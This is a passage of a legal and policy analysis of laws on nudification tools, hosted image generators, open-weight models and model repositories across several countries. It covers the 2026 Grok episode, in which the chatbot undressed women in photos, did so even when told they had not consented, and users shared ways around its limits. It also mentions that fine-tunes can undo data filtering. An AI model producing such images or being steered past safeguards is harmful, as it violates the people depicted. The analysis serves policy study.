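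Several members of the House of Lords thought that this left too much out. Lord Clement-Jones said in March 2026 that the bill did not address general-purpose models that people could easily manipulate into producing the same images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). He was supporting an amendment from Baroness Kidron. Its explanatory statement, published by the UK Parliament, noted that the government had promised to allow providers of other generative AI services to assess this risk, and said that the amendment would require them to do so. Section 46A imposes no such duty. On a natural reading, a general model that can produce abuse images is not one that its developer made for that purpose.

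### Four suppliers in England

The operator of a nudification app is the easiest to convict. A reasonable person would have no doubt about what the app is for, and an operator who accepts photographs without asking who is in them has not taken all reasonable steps. The developer who wrote the software and a reseller who offers it through a bot could also be guilty. An advertiser who only links to the app is harder to convict, because a link may not amount to supplying or offering it, though general English law also punishes people who assist or encourage an offence.

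The publisher in the invented case released an open-weight model for general use and knew nothing of the student. Publishing the weights is supplying a thing, but a reasonable person would probably not consider that the publisher supplied them as a generator of fakes. If a jury disagreed, the publisher would have to defend the precautions it took before release, since it could not control copies already downloaded. The Act does not punish what the publisher did before 29 June 2026. But if the publisher still offers the model for download, each download may count as a new supply, and a court would consider the circumstances at the time of that download, including what the publisher had learned about misuse.

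Someone who publishes a fine-tune of one real woman is more exposed to prosecution. The file does nothing on its own, but the word "facilitating" seems intended to cover components like this. Liability would depend on the use the author intended, as a reasonable person would judge it from the file's name, tags, description and sample pictures. Hawkins and colleagues used similar evidence to classify the variants they studied. If an author trains a file on an actress's portraits and shows her in period costume, the case against him is weak, but it becomes strong if he adds a nude sample or tags the file as explicit.

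The author in the invented case made a different kind of add-on, which improves a model's ability to generate nudity but depicts nobody in particular. He can argue that it generates images of invented people, so it does not generate images "of a person". Prosecutors could reply that it makes nude fakes of real women easier to produce, though the same is true of much of the base model. His description of the file would probably matter most. If he used it to invite users to combine the add-on with a likeness of someone they know, a jury could easily convict.

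The repository is protected until its operators know what it is storing. If the classmate discovers how the student made the picture and reports the add-on, the operators have to decide promptly whether the add-on is a generator. Deleting the file is the safe choice, so repositories may also remove legal adult material. The operators would commit no offence by keeping a file that was not a generator, but a jury would decide whether it was one only after they had kept it.

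If the classmate is 16, section 46A would apply to the same suppliers once it is in force. An author who trained a file to produce sexual images of her could receive five years in prison, and so could anyone who knowingly kept a copy. The publisher of the general model and the author of the nudity add-on would have a good argument that they did not make their files for that purpose.

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have announced a charge under section 66I. The operators of the largest nudification services are often abroad and anonymous, so the first defendants may be small British suppliers.

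### South Korea relies on the law of aiding

The South Korean offences that Bailie compares concern images, not tools. Prosecutors can instead use Article 32 of the Criminal Act, which punishes anyone who aids another person's crime, but less severely than the principal offender. The maximum sentence for helping to make a fake is three and a half years, compared with seven for making one.

In September 2024 police said they were investigating eight Telegram bots that generated sexual fakes, and whether Telegram itself had aided the crimes. Prosecutors might be able to charge the operator of a bot that edits customers' photographs as a joint maker, not just an aider, because the bot does the "editing" or "processing" that the law on fakes prohibits. The maximum sentence for a joint maker is seven years in prison.

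Aiding requires intent, which means the helper must know that he is assisting and that the other person's act is a crime, although conditional intent is enough. Someone who runs a bot that asks for a photograph and returns a nude would find it hard to deny that knowledge. Publishers of general models know only that some unidentified users will commit crimes. Korean courts do not appear to have decided whether that knowledge is enough, but the Supreme Court extended aiding to online intermediaries in 2021, when it held that someone who kept posting links to pirated videos could be guilty of aiding the infringement. A repository operator who knowingly kept distributing a fine-tune for making nude images of classmates would be closer to that case than the publisher of the base model.

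### American states and the objections they face

Supplying a nudification tool is not in itself a federal crime in the United States. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish the resulting images. Federal law also punishes those who intentionally help them, but merely expecting misuse falls well short of intending it.

Some states have gone further. In 2025 Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI child sexual abuse material, an offence close to the British one in section 46A. A California law in force since January 2026 lets victims sue people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making of sexual deepfakes. Under the same law, companies such as the payment firms and web hosts on which nudification sites depend also risk civil liability if they keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site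 after receiving evidence about it. In 2025 Minnesota legislators proposed banning companies from offering nudification, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation.

The best-known suit against nudification tools relied on an older law. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law, arguing that they profited from helping people break state and federal laws on non-consensual and child abuse imagery. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of them were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites. Because that company settled, the court did not rule on its possible defences.

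The main defence would be the First Amendment. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech, but that the state has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. The court upheld an order against a website that distributed software for copying protected DVDs. A narrow ban on tools that turn photos of real people into nude images could survive on that reasoning, because it targets what the tools do. A ban on every model capable of producing such images would be much harder to defend, because it would also restrict a great deal of lawful speech, including pictures of invented adults.

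Bans on possessing tools are also harder to defend where the ruling in Anderegg's case protects people who privately keep obscene images of invented children. The government would have to explain why the software that made the images deserves less protection than the images. Its best answer is that the same software can also depict real children, and images of real children have no such protection.

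Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services a second defence. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state law, including state criminal law, but does not block federal prosecutions. In a 2008 case about a housing website, a federal appeals court held that services lose the protection when they contribute materially to what makes the content illegal. A nudification site would therefore struggle to use it, because the customer supplies an ordinary photograph and the site produces the nude. A repository has a better claim, because other people clearly made the fine-tunes it hosts. How far the protection extends to image generators is unsettled.

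### Australia and the European Union

Australia's federal and state offences also concern images. A person who intentionally helps somebody commit one can be guilty as an accomplice, but neither federal law nor the three state laws in Bailie's comparison contain an offence aimed at tools for making fakes of adults. In July 2025, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to criminalise using the internet to download or distribute tools designed to generate child abuse material. In September 2025 the government said it would restrict nudification tools and make technology companies responsible for blocking them. Its plan focuses on companies that give Australians access, which suits Australia because most suppliers are overseas. Without such laws, the main pressure on suppliers has come from the eSafety Commissioner's warnings.

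The European Union bans nudification systems through product regulation. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the ban was added to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July. Regulators can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's outright bans. The Act covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, and its exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned ones. But the Act distinguishes a complete AI system from the model inside it, so someone who makes an add-on file may be able to argue that they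 never supplied a "system".

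## What must companies that run image generators do?

Because a hosted model runs on its provider's computers, regulators can require the provider to refuse requests, check pictures before delivering them and delete any it has stored. The provider also risks breaking possession laws if it keeps customers' pictures, in a gallery or in logs for investigating abuse, because its servers may then hold AI child sexual abuse material. In South Korea, staff could also break the law by knowingly keeping sexual fakes of adults.

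Most of the legal duties so far are to remove images after somebody complains. Duties to prevent the images are newer and patchier. The largest test of both kinds of duty began around New Year 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X and in a separate app.

### Grok in January 2026

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. Users asked the chatbot to undress women in photographs, and its account on X posted the results. The instructions that xAI had published for the model told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

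The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were three million sexualised images. A New York Times analysis cited by Techyes found at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days, or more than 8,000 an hour. Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports more than 6,000 an hour at one point. But "sexualised" is a broader term than most criminal laws use. A fake of a woman in a swimsuit, for example, is outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act and may be outside the English offences, so an unknown share of these images was probably legal to post.

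xAI first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". X then announced measures against editing real people into revealing clothes, which Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called a "welcome development" on 15 January, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In February the British government described the function as removed.

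Virginia alleges that people could still make synthetic sexual images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened protections, acts against offending accounts and notifies the police.

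### What the investigations have produced

No regulator or court in the four countries appears to have penalised X or xAI over these images by early December 2026.

| Country | Who acted | Action | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Open, no provisional findings |
| Britain | Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February | None announced |
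| United States | Virginia and Oregon | Sued several of Elon Musk's companies on 23 November | Cases just begun |
| Australia | eSafety Commissioner | Asked X about its safeguards in January | No penalty announced |
| South Korea | Media regulator | Asked X for safeguards on 14 January | None announced |
| South Korea | Privacy regulator | Began a preliminary review in January | None announced |

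Ofcom's investigation of X has been the most visible. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, records that Ofcom planned tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts run by its own researchers. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some age-restricted pornography had remained open to accounts that had not proved their age. X fixed the fault, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. It set aside the questions about protecting children from legal but harmful material without making a finding. Ofcom must still issue a provisional notice and hear X's reply before it can fine the company.

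Canada has got further, and in June its privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken federal privacy law (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The commissioner examined, among other things, whether the companies had valid consent to use the personal information of the people depicted. That question arises even if nobody posts the picture, so privacy law is useful against a generator that has no social network attached. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is asking similar questions about how the companies developed and deployed Grok.

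Virginia and Oregon chose consumer protection law. Virginia mainly argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, and it wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the return of any profits. Section 230 should not block a claim about a company's own statements.

Minnesota enacted a direct ban on nudification, proposed in 2025, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for Grok, thinks xAI is right on the law because the ban is so broad that it violates the First Amendment.

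### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI

The Online Safety Act covers services where users see one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

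When Grok's account posted a picture on X, other users could see it, so X's duties on illegal content applied. If somebody made the same picture in the separate Grok app and did not share it, those duties did not apply to xAI. The Act does regulate apps that can generate pornography, but only by requiring them to check users' ages. It could not require xAI to stop an adult from using the app to undress a colleague in a photo.

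The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap by amending the Online Safety Act. The amendments can address "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of "AI services" to commit or facilitate priority offences, the crimes that online services must do most to prevent. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that an AI service is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so the term covers image generators as well as chatbots.

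But ministers do not appear to have used this power yet, so the operator of a standalone generator still has no duty under the Online Safety Act to prevent fakes. The operator may be guilty under section 66I if the service is a nudification tool, but the police would enforce that offence.

The 2026 Act also adds creating and requesting fakes of adults to the list of priority offences. Services must already manage the risk that people will use them to commit priority offences, so a network with a built-in generator, such as X, would have to deal with people making these fakes as well as sharing them.

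### Removing images after a complaint

The table compares the duties to take down synthetic intimate images of adults.

| | United States | Britain | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must remove | "Covered platforms" | Services where users share content, and search services | Whoever receives eSafety's notice | Online services that carry users' public posts |
| Deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | 48 hours after a report | Normally 24 hours after the notice | Without delay once they know |
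| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Planned register to block new uploads | Each notice covers specified material | Large services must filter |
| Maximum penalty for a company | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | About A$825,000 | 3 percent of related revenue |
| In force | Since 19 May 2026 | No start date found | Yes | Yes |

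The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. To have an image removed, the victim or someone acting for her must send a signed request with enough information to find the image, a statement that she did not consent, and her contact details. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), nobody has settled what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies. In its guide for businesses, the FTC tells platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to give each request a number so the victim and the police can track it.

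An image generator has these duties only if it is a covered platform. Covered platforms include websites and apps that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The Act excludes email and broadband providers, as well as services that mainly offer content they select themselves, according to Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*.

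A generator that returns each picture only to the person who asked for it is hardly a forum, so whether it is covered depends on the second half of the definition. The FTC believes nudification sites meet that half. On 20 May the FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 companies that offered such tools and had no process for removal requests. In its template for those letters, the FTC (2026) writes that staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform, but that this is not a formal determination.

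The FTC's reading is plausible for a business that sells a tool for undressing people in images. It would be much harder to apply to a general image generator that refuses such requests and sometimes fails, because producing those images is not its regular business. The same company could still count as a forum if it hosts a public gallery of customers' pictures, so a cautious company with a gallery should set up a removal process now.

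For a private generator, though, a removal duty achieves little. If the student in the invented case had used a hosted model, his classmate would not know that the picture existed. Even if she suspected it, she could not say which account contained it, so the 48 hours would never start.

### The British 48-hour duty

Under the 2026 Act, services where users share content must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and search services must stop it appearing in results. Ministers can designate "trusted flaggers", whose reports help companies decide whether an image is illegal. Ministers can also require companies to pay towards the register of images and to block anything on it, with penalties of up to £3 million. In *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, the UK government promised that a victim would need to report an image only once, after which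 companies would delete each new upload automatically.

Disobeying an Ofcom order to comply with requirements on intimate images is a crime. Osborne Clarke describes this as personal criminal liability. But Ofcom will usually address its orders to the company, so a manager's own risk will depend on whom the order names and on the rules about company officers.

The duty does not seem to apply yet, because ministers do not appear to have announced a start date. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. That warning probably concerned Ofcom's own rules on detecting known images, which it was already considering in February.

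Like the Online Safety Act, the duty applies to social networks and search engines, so a standalone generator would have to comply only if ministers extended the duty to cover it.

### Australia's duties to prevent

Australia has gone furthest in regulating the generator itself. An industry standard under its Online Safety Act applies to "high impact" generative AI services, broadly those that can produce pornography or more extreme material and lack controls that make the risk negligible. Providers must assess how people could misuse the service, build in safeguards, test the model and fix the problems they find. Companies that don't comply risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

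eSafety used the standard in September 2025 against a British company whose nudification sites attracted about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Pupils had used them to make fakes of schoolmates. eSafety found that the sites advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. The company received a formal warning, the first step in enforcement, and by November it had blocked Australians from its three services.

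According to eSafety (2026), the services soon relaunched under a new owner with compulsory age checks and other safety measures. The same announcement covered another nudification service, based in Argentina, which was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month in March 2026 and had not answered the regulator. eSafety gave it 14 days to keep children out, under codes on age-restricted material that had taken effect two months earlier. If it refuses, eSafety can seek a penalty in court or order search engines to stop listing it.

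These cases show how much the rules focus on protecting children. The industry standard targets the worst material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, and the age-restriction codes protect children from seeing pornography. Neither requires a service to check that adults in uploaded photographs have consented. A nudification site that blocks pictures of children and admits only adults could comply with both and still produce fake nudes of its customers' colleagues. The government has announced a ban on such services, and eSafety says it will use its existing powers until the ban takes effect.

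The regulator's response to Grok was milder. In January eSafety reported that complaints about the chatbot had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks, and wrote to X asking how it prevented misuse. The number of complaints is a poor measure of misuse, because Grok had produced millions of images and many of the women pictured would never have seen them.

### South Korea regulates companies more lightly than viewers

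After the Nth Room case, South Korea required online services to delete illegal sexual images once they learned of them, and required larger services to filter uploads. The rules cover both fake and genuine footage, but only in public posts, not in private chat rooms. Social networks must also name an official responsible for protecting minors and file a report each year, according to the Free Press Journal's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors*.

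On 14 January 2026 South Korea's media regulator asked X for a plan to prevent illegal use of Grok and to limit minors' access. It also demanded information about training data, filtering standards and who was accountable for the service there, according to AJP's *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows*. The Korea Times reported later that month that the privacy regulator had begun checking whether the matter fell within its powers. In February the privacy regulator joined its foreign counterparts in a statement on AI-generated images.

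The country's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January, during the affair. It requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and to label generated pictures that people could mistake for real. Labels help viewers recognise a fake, but they do little for the woman in it. She may feel violated, as one of Rotondo's victims did, even when nobody is deceived.

South Korea's AI law requires less of companies that run image generators than Australia's standard does. Its administrative fines are capped at 30 million won, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. Under the country's 2024 law, a person who watches one sexual deepfake can be fined the same amount or imprisoned.

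### Which safeguards are enough?

Under the Online Safety Act, a social network or search service that takes the measures Ofcom recommends in its codes of practice counts as complying with the duties those measures address. Those duties do not apply to a standalone generator, so the codes give it no such assurance. Companies usually use hash matching to meet removal duties. The company computes a hash, a short code derived from a reported image, and compares it with the hashes of other files. An exact hash changes with any alteration to the file, but perceptual hashes, which Orrick suggests, can still match an altered copy. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes of images showing adults with StopNCII.org, and of those showing minors with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that other sites can block the same images.

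Hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated picture, because nobody has reported it yet. To prevent new fakes, a provider has to screen the request, the uploaded photograph and the output. Software can estimate, with some errors, whether a picture shows nudity or a child, but it cannot tell from the picture whether the person shown consented. The safest rule is to refuse to undress or sexualise any recognisable person unless the provider has verified that person's identity and agreement. Following this rule would also be a sensible start towards the "all reasonable steps" defence in section 66I.

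In the Grok affair, xAI's restrictions on X did little good if the separate app still accepted the same requests. Charging for access leaves a payment record that could help police identify an offender, but it does not stop the customer from making the image. Providers also need to keep testing after release, because users share ways around the safeguards.

Strict filters refuse some lawful requests, including requests for pictures of consenting adults and probably for some medical or artistic nudity. Takedown rules with short deadlines encourage companies to delete images before checking them. Techyes reports that free speech advocates fear a government could use the American Act against its opponents while sparing friendly platforms.

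### Collecting fines from companies abroad

The FTC does not appear to have announced a penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the first six months of enforcement. In September it was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored their removal requests (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). If each ignored request counts as a separate violation, a thousand could cost a platform $53 million. That should worry a large American company more than an anonymous nudification site.

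Britain has the same difficulty with sites that have no assets in the country. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service, or internet providers block it, but only while the service is breaking its duties. A site can therefore block British users, leave its fine unpaid and return later. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety asked Parliament to consider letting courts issue these orders for an unpaid fine alone (Griffiths, 2026). He also suggested orders that Ofcom could extend to copies of a blocked site without going back to court.

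## What must open-weight developers and model repositories do?

None of the four countries appears to have a rule listing what the publisher of an open-weight image model must do before releasing it. The duties on hosted models only work if the provider can refuse a request, check a picture or close an account, and publishers of open weights can do none of this after release. Regulators have therefore turned to the repositories, which still decide what people can easily find and download. Payment companies have also pressured these sites, and in 2025 probably got more models deleted than any law did.

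### Fine-tunes of real people before the 2025 bans

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted fine-tuned models of real people and found nearly all of them on Civitai. Uploaders there tagged 34,439 variants "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, and four in five of these were small LoRA add-ons. The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, excluding those with few downloads. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

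Uploads accelerated after Flux came out in August 2024. That December, users added almost 2,400 celebrity variants to Civitai, and 44 percent of the site's Flux add-ons were of real people. One account had uploaded 975 variants, though about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Few can have done it for the money, since tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500. Not every subject was famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

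People can also use a likeness for harmless pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude". Sexual use was probably more common than those tags suggest, because Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people on the site but did allow the models, so an uploader who showed only clothed examples broke no rule. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* reports a similar total from a separate dataset. Roughly 33,000 of the 221,304 add-on files on Civitai in January 2025, or about 15 percent, imitated particular people.

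### Australia's "model distribution platforms"

Australia appears to be the only one of the four countries with a regulatory category for model repositories. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), in force since 22 December 2024, calls them "model distribution platforms". A service qualifies if one of its purposes is to make machine learning models available and it lets users upload them. The rules also apply to foreign sites to the extent that they serve users in Australia. A publisher that offers only its own model from its own website falls outside the category.

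The platform's terms must require account holders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that anyone will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The terms must also let the platform restrict or delete a misused model and suspend the user. A company that uploads its weights to a repository has to accept these terms, so the standard affects publishers indirectly.

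If the platform learns that an uploader has broken this rule, it must enforce its terms, and in court it would have to produce evidence of what it did. It must let users report illegal material, including pictures made elsewhere with a model from the site, then investigate and tell the complainant the result. It also needs systems to deter and disrupt attempts to use the site for child exploitation or pro-terror material. When eSafety asks for a report, the platform must state how many models it found in breach and what it did about them.

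Companies that run generators have heavier duties than repositories, including regular testing of their models. Repositories normally don't have to assess the risks of their service in advance or scan it for known abuse images. A repository that lets visitors run models on its own computers still has only the lighter duties, even though it could filter requests like any other host.

If a platform learns that someone has used a model from its site to make child exploitation material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. This duty could reach general-purpose models, because offenders have probably misused every popular open-weight image model at some point. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), a set of released letters, contains an example. In May 2025, the regulator told GitHub, a code-sharing site, that research had linked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to abuse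 material and that the same or a very similar model was still available there.

GitHub replied that it was not a model distribution platform, because its purpose is managing code and it limits file sizes. eSafety answered that distributing models need only be one purpose of a service, and that the category also covers supporting code and documentation. GitHub then objected that it could not detect misuse of models it does not run. This is true, but several of the main duties begin only when a platform learns of a problem, and a platform can act on a report without having seen the image being made.

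A second set of Australian rules, covering pornography and other age-restricted material, took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. Under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), repositories must tell customers to follow Australian content law, take proportionate action against those who don't, and give users a way to get in touch about breaches. A repository's existing terms may be enough.

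Neither set of rules targets fakes of adults. In the invented case, the repository could keep the add-on that improves nudity, and probably even a model fine-tuned to depict the adult classmate, without breaching either set. If she were 16 and someone reported that the student had used the add-on to make a sexual picture of her, the repository would have to investigate and take appropriate action.

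### What Hugging Face changed

In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety warned it that Australians were using models from the site to make abuse material, some of it depicting real children. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk of people using their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach from a user's report or its own checks, it must enforce the terms or risk a penalty.

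Hugging Face's earlier *Terms of Service* (2022) banned unlawful content and made users responsible for what they posted, but left removal to the company's sole discretion. The new clause closely follows the wording of the Australian standard. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page that tracks the company's rules, lists the clause under a heading about Australian users, while eSafety described it as binding on all account holders, so it is unclear how strictly Hugging Face applies it outside Australia.

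The clause also does not define an appropriate step. A large publisher could cite filtered training data or testing before release, but a hobbyist who trained an add-on in an afternoon may have little to cite beyond a warning in the description.

For fakes of adults, Hugging Face relies on its own policy, which bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, and one for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some of the files after the reporters sent it a list, but left others online and did not ban the main uploaders.

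If that happened today, Australia could penalize Hugging Face for ignoring a report about the model of the teenage-looking actress, but probably not for ignoring reports about the adults. If the English offence applies to American companies at all, Hugging Face could also lose the British hosting exemption for any file that counts as a generator.

### Why Civitai banned models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people, whatever their purpose. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to payment processors that did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. It reports that researchers found the site had deleted at least 50,000 such models. Hawkins and colleagues counted fewer, but at December's rate of uploads the total would have reached about 46,000 by May.

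Other accounts give the law a larger role. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites both new regulations and payment companies, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the change as a response to expected scrutiny. But no law in the four countries required Civitai to delete a fine-tune of an actress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed that month, covers images, not models. The Australian standard concerns children and terrorism. New laws may have made payment companies more cautious, but those companies had direct power over Civitai because it sells credits to its users.

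In July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain because of the cost and legal risk of complying with the Online Safety Act. The block reduced its exposure to Ofcom's fines but removed no models, and people who hide their location could presumably still use the site.

| Change | Date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai tightened its content rules | April 2025 | Probably payment companies |
| Civitai banned models of real people | May 2025 | Payment companies, perhaps influenced by new laws |
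| Civitai blocked British users | July 2025 | Britain's Online Safety Act |
| Hugging Face made uploaders reduce the risk of misuse | Announced November 2025 | Australia's industry standard |

Civitai was still operating in 2026. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for harmful purposes. By 31 May they had found 23,947, including 10,678 on Civitai, more than on any other site. They count as harmful any use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, such as sexualised poses and copyright infringement, which means many of these models are legal.

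### Where the deleted models went

Users began copying Civitai's models before the site deleted them. By July 2025 they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted, according to 404 Media. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed what each file was.

Deleted models also survive in archives. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on 4chan, found that users shared almost all of their sexual models through one archive site. Of the models they shared there, 63 percent had disappeared from their original repository at least once but were still available. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 percent of models were still accessible after being banned from their original site.

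The two percentages measure different things, and neither is the proportion of deleted models that survived. The 63 percent covers models that people on one forum chose to share, and users have more reason to post an archive link when the original is gone. The 12 percent is a share of all the models Wang and colleagues found, most of which had not been banned by any site.

Some sharing also appears to have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in posts about such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's removals. In September a user wrote that one skilled maker shared his files only through a peer-to-peer network "because he is American". If that was true, American law had changed how he distributed his files but had not stopped him.

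The ban has probably made these models harder for casual users to find. Wang and colleagues classified only 935 models across all eight sites as likenesses of real people, while Civitai alone had 34,439 celebrity variants 17 months earlier. Part of the difference is due to their keyword search, which would miss files with generic names. Still, someone who wants a fake of an actress can no longer find a model by typing her name into the largest site. Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer fakes as a result.

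Companies also host some of these models. Wang and colleagues identified two that let customers run 3,930 of them remotely. These companies can see and refuse requests, so the duties on hosted models fit them much better than they fit the original publishers.

### What a publisher can do before release

A publisher can leave sexual images out of the training data so that the model never learns to draw nudity well, but users can reverse this with a fine-tune. For that reason, Hawkins and colleagues think stronger filters and cleaner data have limited value, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* makes the same point about cleaning large public datasets. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of paid requests on Civitai, found that most buyers asked for LoRAs, which can make a model do things its publisher never intended.

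Filtering may be harder to undo than these studies suggest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from language models' training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models given safeguards only after training. Filtered image models might regain the missing ability faster, because pictures of naked people are much easier to collect than specialist texts on biological weapons.

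Older models also limit the benefit, because a new release does not withdraw them and users who want sexual images can keep using them. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, although another company, Stability AI, had already released later versions trained on more strictly filtered data.

Publishers can also set licence terms and gate downloads by making people log in and accept conditions first. Black Forest Labs does both for the most popular version of Flux, and lists non-consensual nudity among the prohibited uses. Even so, 35 percent of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it for others. The terms are more useful against people who publish fine-tunes openly, because the original model's publisher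 can identify a breach and ask the repository to remove the file.

Staged release means giving access to a small group before everyone else. It works badly if the first group receives the weights. In August 2022, Stability AI gave researchers the weights of the first Stable Diffusion, and someone leaked them online before the public release. A company can keep more control by first offering the model as a hosted service, where it can watch for misuse and fix problems before it publishes the weights. It still cannot recall them after publication.

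None of these measures will stop a determined user, but they affect how much skill and effort misuse takes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that companies' choices shape misuse in predictable ways. If a court in England treated a model as a generator, records of these precautions would also help its publisher argue that it had taken "all reasonable steps".

### Objections from open-source developers

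Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would concentrate power in a few large companies. Hugging Face says in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that open development lets many people work on AI that reflects their own needs and values, and helps them examine possible harms. It concedes that openness also means less control over risk. The argument for openness is strong for general models, which researchers need to study and artists use for lawful work, but much weaker for hosting a fine-tune whose only purpose is to make nudes of a named woman.

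Platforms can judge what they host, although they say they cannot police what people do with a download, as GitHub told eSafety. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub bans projects designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, and considers how a project is configured and marketed. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI child sexual abuse material. They found no models there designed for photorealistic images of children, although Civitai hosted thousands of models of adult celebrities at the time.

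A ban on all models of real people is broader than needed to prevent sexual fakes. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among the deleted files, which people might want for satire. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking uploaders for evidence of the depicted person's consent. This would protect private individuals, but it could also block satire of Putin, who would be unlikely to consent. A site could exempt political figures from the consent rule and still refuse sexual content, though it would have to decide who counts as a political figure.

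Small sites object to the cost of complying with many countries' laws. Civitai's withdrawal from Britain supports their objection, since British users lost access to lawful models as well as harmful ones. The Australian standard partly addresses this problem by making the action required of a service depend on its scale and reach.

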